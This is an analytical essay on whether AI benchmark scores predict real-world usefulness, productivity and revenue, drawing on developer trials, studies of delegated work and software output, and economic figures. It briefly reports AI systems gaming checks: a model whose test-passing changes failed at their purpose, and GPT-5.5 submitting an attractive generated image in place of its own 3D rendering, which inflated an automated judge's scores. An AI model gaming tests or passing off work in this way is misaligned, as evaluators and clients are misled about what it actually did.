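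Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also had them judge 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores.

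Maintainers rejected some changes for style or for not following the project's conventions. More seriously, some changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, produced many more changes that passed the tests than its predecessor did, but maintainers also found more passing changes that failed at their main purpose. One would expect this if training had rewarded passing tests for its own sake. METR does not report whether such failures became rarer in later models. It describes Claude Opus 4's improvement mainly as turning changes that failed the tests into changes with only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's mainly as better code quality.

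METR reported weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance widened. It estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

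Even if the 9.6-point shortfall is real, it doesn't indicate a break in the link between test scores and maintainers' acceptance. The number of problems on which a model passed the tests rose from 30 of 95 to 63 of 95 in about 15 months, or roughly 28 percentage points a year. If maintainers had accepted exactly half of the passing changes throughout, acceptance would have risen by 14 points a year, 14 points slower than the scores, and the measured shortfall was smaller than that. A forecaster who estimated acceptance in 2024 by halving the scores could have used the same rule a year later and still been about right.

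But a factor of one half would not suit every developer's models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of problems (61, 60 and 63), yet the maintainers were much more critical of the quality of GPT-5's code. The study also measured only a single attempt by each agent, without feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. Agents might have fixed many of the faults if they had received feedback or better instructions.

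### Trials with working developers

METR's best-known test of usefulness measured time instead of quality. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark without help.

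A simple calculation shows how a model that often succeeds can still cost time:

time saved = p · T − c

Here p is the chance that the model's work is usable, T is the time the person would have needed alone, and c is the time spent writing the request, waiting, and checking the result. If a task takes two hours and the model succeeds 45% of the time, the expected saving is 54 minutes before subtracting c. If c is an hour, the person loses six minutes on average. People who know a project well have less to gain because they would have finished quickly without the model.

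Those models are long out of date, and METR has repeated the experiment with newer ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a material speed-up, but warns that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one.

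The bias can be large. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the rest, it would save her 25% of her time. But if she keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will measure no effect.

Many developers now also run several agents on different tasks at once, so the time it takes to finish one task no longer shows how much of the person's time it took. An agent might need 90 minutes for a job that would take a person an hour, and still free most of that hour. The two trials suggest that AI went from slowing experienced programmers down to speeding them up within about a year. They can't support a fitted line from benchmark scores to time saved, because the second trial's numbers depend heavily on what the developers left out.

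### Delegated work inside OpenAI

AI companies can study the work their own staff already give to agents. OpenAI did this for its researchers in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. The last two rows of the table below apply METR's curve to these figures, treating 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two bands.

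| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without help, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Finished without help, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Both results come from the same four percentages, but the 80% figure is much less reliable because all four are far from 80%. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been slightly different from 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes (at 33%) or 10 minutes (at 37%), while the 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 hours.

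The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running models and serving them to users. A team that made three monitoring requests for every request for serving code would see about 66% success, and a team with the opposite mix would see about 39%. Serving code may be harder because it has to fit into a large existing system. Ease of checking doesn't explain the difference by itself, since a programmer can usually test whether serving code works.

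The figures cover only the work researchers chose to give to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the result as agents completing 46% of multi-hour research jobs, but the 46% excludes any job a researcher kept because an agent seemed unlikely to complete it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

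People also give agents harder work as models improve, which pushes success rates down. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Suppose the success rate of a company's agents rises from 60% to 75% on short tasks and from 13% to 35% on long ones, while long tasks grow from a fifth to three-fifths of all tasks. The overall success rate would stay at about 51%.

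Separating tasks by length, as OpenAI did, removes that problem, but tasks of the same length may still have become harder. A three-hour task that researchers delegated in March may have been a well-defined piece of coding, while one from October may have been a vague request that nobody would have given an agent in spring. In that case, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. Better choice of tasks would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

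An agent can also be useful without finishing a task unaided. One that needs a single correction during a six-hour job may still save most of the day. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. Those results left out tasks whose outcome OpenAI's automatic classifier couldn't establish, and OpenAI changed its method before November, so the two reports can't be combined into one series.

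The value of an agent can rise much faster than its success rate. If requesting and checking a three-hour task takes 30 minutes, an agent with a 23% success rate saves 11 minutes on average, and one with a 46% success rate saves 53 minutes. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, but their answer still suggests that agents can be quite useful even if they fail half the time.

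### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the OpenAI data, and similar data from Google, to estimate time horizons on each company's own work. He compared these with the horizons that benchmarks would predict, which he got by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon at 80% success. For the models each company was using, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as his estimate at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

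His larger ratios, 133 and 177, compare the companies' work with the frontier on September 1, which his conversion puts at 26.7 hours. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is reasonably close to the 16 minutes in the table.

One of three replies Naam lists to his argument is that the ECI may be the wrong index to use. His method converts the index to a horizon and then the horizon to work, so an error in the first conversion would look like a failure of the second. METR's own November measurements provide a check on the first conversion. The longest horizon METR reported was 27 hours at 50% success. On METR's usual curve, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, or a little over five hours, far below Naam's 26.7. But that is still 27 times his figure for OpenAI and 36 times his figure for Google.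 The reply is therefore a good objection to the ratios of 133 and 177, but the ratios of 33 and 41 roughly hold.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Claude Fable 5 held the record on the index on September 1, so the larger ratios compare an Anthropic model's score with work done by other companies' agents. The smaller ratios match each company's work to the models it was using, so a lead for Anthropic can't explain them. Claude could still do more useful work than other models with the same score, as the maintainers' reviews suggest earlier Claude models did.

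Public evidence can't settle whether success on benchmark tasks carries over to real work. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Because of that definition, and because Claude produced some of the ratings, the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

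The third reply is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but real work includes many of them. If a tenth of the tasks in OpenAI's October data were impossible, agents would have completed 51% and 39% of the others, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If a fifth were impossible, the horizon would rise to 44 minutes, and no agent or person could complete more than 80% of the full set. Impossible tasks make 80% a poor threshold for real work, but accounting for them reduces the gap by less than a factor of three.

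A difference in how OpenAI and METR count human time could matter more. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to the code. When it compared outside contractors with its own staff on a few of its internal problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task it counts as 12 minutes might be one to four hours on METR's scale. That would account for most of a 33-fold gap. Much of the gap would then reflect what the staff know about their project, which agents and outsiders lack. By comparison, the systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered would change horizons by only a factor of 2.3.

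Horizons of around 10 minutes also fall within the 2-to-30-minute range where Fithian found METR's difficulty curve nearly flat. If OpenAI's work has a similar flat stretch, a small gain in reliability could raise the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut Naam's ratio from 33 to 13, with little change in what the agents can do.

At 50% success, where the OpenAI data are more reliable, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours in the table. A roughly tenfold gap in task length therefore seems well supported, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from the agents and how much from how each side defines and times tasks.

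### A conversion nobody had tested

To show that the link between benchmark scores and real work broke, someone would need to measure both before and after the supposed break. The few paired results don't show a break. Maintainers accepted about half of the code that passed the benchmark both early and late in METR's sample. METR's first developer trial, one of the earliest serious tests of the link, found that AI slowed developers down when people had expected it to speed them up. Forecasters who drew conclusions about jobs from benchmark scores had to assume how well the scores carried over, and evidence since 2025 shows that their assumption was too generous from the start.

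Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be a break if it held up. METR found in November that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, a rate that gives 3.9-fold growth in seven months. The 50% horizon inside OpenAI grew 2.6-fold in seven months. This fits Naam's claim, but the comparison relies on two months of data from one company, whose researchers were changing what they delegated throughout.

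Whether the gap stays constant or grows makes a large difference to a forecast. At METR's rate, METR's longest horizon would go from 27 hours to a 40-hour working week in about two months. Delegated work at OpenAI, starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, would reach 40 hours in about 15 months if it grew at the same rate, keeping the gap constant. If it kept doubling every five months, the gap would grow and it would take about 21 months.

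## How do benchmark scores relate to economic effects?

An AI agent that finished every task it received would still speed up only those tasks. Whether a firm produces more, or an economy grows faster, also depends on the rest of the work. Forecasters who use benchmark scores to predict growth or jobs have mostly had to guess how faster tasks translate into output, but studies from 2026 now supply some numbers for software. They have found very large gains in writing code, modest gains in product releases, and none in how much people use the products. Simple arithmetic explains much of the drop between stages, and it also implies that a given rise in benchmark scores could come to add far more output, even if models kept improving at the same pace.

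### From a score to a productivity figure

A more capable model raises measured productivity only after people adopt it, firms reorganise work around it, the reorganised work produces more of something customers want, and statisticians count the result.

Generative AI has gained users quickly, but they use it for a small share of their working hours. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that it reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rose by between 0.1% and 0.9%. Programmers use it much more. *Who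 is using AI to code?* (2026), by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

Reorganisation usually takes longer than adoption, because someone has to decide who will check the AI's work and what the people who used to do that work will do instead. Output is also limited by what customers will buy. Official productivity is market output per hour worked, so it misses most of the value of a free chatbot. Stanford HAI reports an estimate of $172 billion a year, a little over half a percent of GDP, for the US consumer surplus from generative AI, which is the value users get beyond what they pay.

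A single line fitted from benchmark scores to productivity multiplies all these conversions together, so it would become inaccurate if any one of them changed.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI does a share s of it k times as fast. That share now takes s/k, while the rest still takes 1 − s. Therefore

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. If AI does 30% of a job (s = 0.3) ten times as fast (k = 10), the job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so it goes 1.37 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 70% would remain, so the job could go at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast.

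| Share of the work AI covers | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

When AI covers 30% of the work, increasing its speedup on that work from 10 times to 100 times raises total output by only 4%, compared with 74% when it covers 90%. A forecaster who fitted a line during the 30% period would conclude, correctly for that period, that better models add little output. That line would badly underestimate the gains if AI began to cover the remaining 70%.

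Each additional point of coverage raises the speed-up by more than the one before. At k = 10, going from 30% to 40% of the work raises the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.56, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 3.57 to 5.26, a gain almost nine times as large. This is a slope change, as defined earlier, and it can happen without any change in AI progress.

Time spent checking AI's work also limits the speed-up. If AI does an entire job ten times as fast but a person has to spend a fifth of the original time checking it, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 3.3. If checking time stays the same, faster models could raise that to 5 at most.

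The formula assumes that the mix of work stays fixed and that people can move the time they save to the remaining work, but neither assumption is quite true. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than others. If clients respond to cheaper work by commissioning more ambitious work, a value of s measured on last year's jobs is out of date.

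### Software, stage by stage

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers leave a record of every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many who appeared not to use AI in the same year were probably using it privately. The table shows developers' activity after they adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

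| Stage | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. To see whether people use the finished software, Demirer and colleagues also tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, with sharp increases on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months, as measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen on any of the four, and a growing share never reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

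Demirer and colleagues explain the attenuation with a model in which the output of each stage combines with human effort at the next. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, which shows how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In the standard equation for such a model, with equal weights on the two inputs (an assumption made here for simplicity), multiplying the earlier stage's output by k multiplies the next stage's by

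(0.5 · k^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code then raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by 26%. At the stage after that, the 26% gain shrinks to 10%. The estimated elasticity is below 0.5, the value that would give the bottleneck formula exactly, so it implies tighter limits than the table of speed-ups does. Releases rose by as much as 30% because, by the paper's estimates, agents also help at stages after writing code.

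The paper's figures allow a rough check of whether the relationship between commits and releases changed as the tools improved. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, which works out at about 24% more releases per doubling of commits. With all three generations of tools, the figure is about 19%. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that a doubling of commits now leads to a larger increase in releases, even though agents can do far more than autocomplete.

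Long-run trends in software output are harder to interpret than a matched comparison. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that Python packages created after ChatGPT's launch had 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those created in 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, possibly because more projects were automating their releases. A forecaster who fitted AI capability to that series would attribute an older trend to AI.

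Demirer and colleagues could not see most software that companies write for internal use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one such company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer ordered staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise.

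It is less clear how much of the doubling came from AI. The main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods give increases of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate is not statistically significant. Both methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work to reach the target.

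The bottleneck appeared in code review. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by moving review to AI. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. This raised s in the formula because AI took over a stage that people used to do. The flat reversion rate is reassuring, but it covers only faults that somebody noticed, and people were looking less closely. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of changes at the end, down from 39%.

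This was also close to a best case, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its use. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

### Tests built from paid work

Some newer benchmarks are meant to link scores more closely to economic effects by testing models on work that people are paid to do. GDPval, from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional.

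When the GDPval benchmark launched in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDPval*, had described progress as roughly linear, but a linear trend can't continue for long on a scale that ends at 100%.

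More recent results, from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, no longer compare models with humans, only with one another. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, against 1600 for the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the usual chess-style scale, that gap means Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of direct comparisons between the two. A forecaster can't tell from these ratings how often either model's work would satisfy an employer.

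The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, is much harder. It has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of that sixfold rise may come from changes in the test conditions, since the newer models had better software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result.

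GPT-5.5 matched professionals on 85% of the paid tasks in GDPval and 6% of those in the Remote Labor Index. If a forecaster used these figures as s, the ceiling on the speed-up would be 6.6 with GDPval and 1.07 with the Remote Labor Index. Neither benchmark is a random sample of work. GDPval asks for documents, spreadsheets and presentations from complete instructions, while the Remote Labor Index includes many visual projects that require specialised programs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both improve. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do whole jobs.

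In the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. A time horizon fitted to these projects would be meaningless, because time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder for AI. For example, models still fail to transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finish some work in minutes that takes people hours.

The other example is an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety calibrated on four earlier models. The judge accepted about 3% of those models' projects, close to the human rate. On newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted only 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so the rankings alone would not have revealed the failure. Newer models may be better at producing work that looks finished. In one architecture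 project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

### What the official figures show

US labour productivity rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That is close to the average since the Second World War. Over roughly the same period, the best GDPval score rose from about half to well over four-fifths.

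Quarterly productivity figures are too noisy to show much about AI's economic effects. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports annualised growth of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing. The first estimate for the previous quarter, which Newsroom America reported in August, was 1.4%. Someone could therefore support either view of whether AI is raising productivity by choosing which quarter to cite.

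Productivity growth would also look normal if AI's effects were real but still confined to a few occupations. If software makes up 3% of an economy and AI raises its output by 30% over three years, that adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, far less than the usual swing between quarters. The official figures are therefore good evidence against a very large effect by autumn 2026, but poor evidence about smaller ones.

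### Revenue as a rival measure

Some forecasters look at what customers pay for AI instead of benchmarks or official statistics. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A company that pays more for AI is probably getting more out of it, and competition from free models, if anything, keeps prices below the value of the work. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

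Faster growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic need not mean that the conversion from benchmark scores to revenue is getting steeper. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If Anthropic starts with a tenth of the combined revenue, and the two companies keep growing at 3.5-fold and 10-fold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The total accelerates at constant company growth rates because Anthropic makes up more of it each year. Anthropic also grew unusually fast for a few months. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion by April 2026. Part of this was probably business that OpenAI would otherwise have had.

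In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, using a broader definition than OpenAI's usual one. Axios reported in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts revenue. On OpenAI's usual basis, the figure was about $50 billion. It was still about that at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

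The two definitions differ by a factor of 1.4, or three to four months of growth at OpenAI's earlier pace. That error is tolerable in a forecast of when revenue will reach some level, but it matters much more in estimates of growth. An analyst who compared a June figure on the narrow definition with a September figure on the broad one, and then annualised the change, would overstate the annual growth factor almost fourfold (1.4 to the fourth power). Both definitions are defensible, since the broad one is closer to what customers spend and the narrow one to what the company receives. But someone compiling a series for the whole industry could easily add OpenAI's narrow figure to Anthropic's broad one, and the total would have no clear meaning.

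Here the outcome variable changed, so a forecaster with a good model would have appeared to miss by 40% in September and to be right again in October. Most worries about changed instruments concern a forecast's inputs, such as a revised set of test tasks.

Revenue also measures what AI costs its users, which can grow much faster than what they produce with it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The spending may well have been worthwhile, since $856 is small next to a programmer's monthly salary. But using it to measure the growth in the company's output would have given an overestimate by more than a factor of ten.

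### How quickly could the bottlenecks give way?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to take decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it, and both from adoption and wider diffusion, which happen only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. They cite electric power as a precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only when they redesigned buildings and workflows around many small motors. On this view, s grows slowly however capable models become, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The small gain in older code repositories and the 2024 figures on hours of use are consistent with this argument.

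By contrast, the same company took about a year to hand AI most of its code review, a stage that people once regarded as essential. The experience of one software firm with unlimited access is not a reliable guide to how quickly hospitals or courts will change, but it shows that an organisation can change quickly when the pressure is strong enough. New firms also have no old workflows to redesign, although the flat downloads suggest that winning customers is then the slow part.

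Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give a different reason for weak productivity statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first invest in new processes and skills, and national accounts record little of that investment as output. If a firm with 100 workers who make 100 units moves five of them to redesigning how the work is done, measured output falls to 95 for the same hours. If the redesign later raises output to 110, measured productivity rises by 16%, although the firm produces only 10% more than at the start. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth early on and overstate it later. When they counted such investments related to computer hardware and software, they calculated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure.

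If AI follows a J-curve, in which productivity dips after adoption and then recovers, a conversion from benchmark scores to economic effects would be too shallow if fitted during the dip and too steep if fitted during the recovery. Weak productivity figures alone can't show that AI is on such a curve, because a technology with no large benefits to come would produce the same figures for a while. A study by He and colleagues found no dip in code output, which rose about 12% as soon as developers adopted AI, though that number would not reflect the extra work for reviewers.

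Data on how much of the working day people use AI could distinguish slow diffusion from delayed gains better than another year of productivity figures. If diffusion is slow, most workers should still be using AI for a small part of the day. If the gains are delayed, workers should already be using AI heavily and companies should be spending heavily on training and new processes, while output lags. The company in the study by He and colleagues looks more like a case of delayed gains, and the American economy of 2024 looked like a case of slow diffusion.

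Others expect a sudden change once AI becomes reliable enough, because errors compound across steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time finishes the whole job 36% of the time, and at 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time. More reliable AI may also need less checking. In the earlier example, AI did a whole job ten times as fast, but someone spent a fifth of the original time on checks. If the checks fell to a fiftieth of the original time, the speed-up would go from 3.3 to 8.3, while a benchmark that was already near its ceiling might hardly move.

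*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to look for abrupt jumps in AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. It found little sign of such jumps. AI mostly improved gradually across a wide range of tasks at once. This is good evidence against the idea that AI capability arrives suddenly in one occupation after another. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because a gradual rise in AI's success rate can suddenly make it worth buying once the work pays for itself.

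The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of where the break-even point might be. The average project paid the freelancer $600. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per attempt and succeeded on 15.8% of projects, so each accepted project cost at most about $950, excluding the cost of checking. At the same budget, a 25% success rate would lower the maximum cost to $600, and a 50% rate would lower it to $300. Projects differ in price and difficulty, and clients could already save money by giving AI only the ones it does well. If buyers break even at different times, total use will climb steadily. The relationship between benchmark scores and economic effects would change abruptly only if many buyers broke even at about the same time. This is most likely when one new model becomes good enough at a kind of work that thousands of firms buy in much the same form.

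## Is AI-assisted research changing the conversions again?

Nearly all the conversions described so far come from years in which people did almost all AI research. During 2026, AI took over a growing share of that work at the leading companies. If this speeds up research, capability will rise faster each year than the old trends predict, and probably also faster for a given amount of training compute. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models seem to have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. But Anthropic has kept most of that evidence secret, and part of the speedup may be a one-time jump. Forecasters therefore have to assess a possible structural break while it is still happening.

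### How capability feeds back into research

When people do the research, progress depends on the number of researchers and how much compute they have. Both have grown fairly steadily, which is one reason forecasts that extend a straight line over time have worked so well. Once AI does part of the research, progress also depends on how good the current models are, so each improvement helps produce the next.

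Suppose a capability index gains 10 points a year while people do all the research. Above a score of 150, models become useful to researchers, and each further point adds half a point a year to the pace:

rate of progress = 10 + 0.5 · (score − 150)

A forecaster who extends the old line from 150 expects scores of 160, 170 and 180 after one, two and three years. The equation gives 163, 184 and 220. The error after one year is 3 points, which is easy to mistake for noise, but after three years it is 40. The forecaster could not have estimated the 0.5 from the old data, because no earlier model had been good enough to help.

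Diminishing returns work against this feedback. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and each new one takes more work. Companies used to make up for this by hiring people and buying compute. If they don't buy compute faster, AI has to speed researchers up by more and more to sustain a faster pace of progress. The feedback could therefore lead to a faster but steady rate of progress, or even fade, instead of compounding.

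Cotra also works out how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. AI help does not make training compute grow faster, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, they would have to improve three times as fast; if they account for two-thirds, 2.5 times. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows as before, then

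speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in research labour)

and researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. After allowing for the easy discoveries already used up, Cotra arrives at about ten times, though she calls this very uncertain.

Others disagree about how much a speed-up in labour speeds up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that the AI Futures Project's model requires about an eightfold speed-up in labour to double the rate of progress, whereas a statement by Anthropic implied about fortyfold. If each relation is a power law and researchers work 12 times as fast, progress would be 2.3 times as fast on the first estimate and 1.6 times as fast on the second. Nobody has had the data to fit this relation, because researchers have never before sped up by nearly that much.

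### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports that the slope of the AECI trend rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break.

The range is so wide because a single model, Mythos Preview, drives the result. With the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The second increase is much larger because the same jump is spread over two months instead of four or five.

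Nine days later Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and acknowledged that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports. The system card for Opus 4.7 compared both models with a line through eight earlier models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it and Mythos Preview about 5.8, which equal about one month and five months of progress at the earlier rate.

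If Anthropic's research had sped up generally, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 should both have been well above the line. The comparison therefore favours explanations specific to Mythos Preview, but it is not decisive, because announcement dates are a poor guide to when a company did the work, and Opus 4.7 may reflect decisions made before any speed-up.

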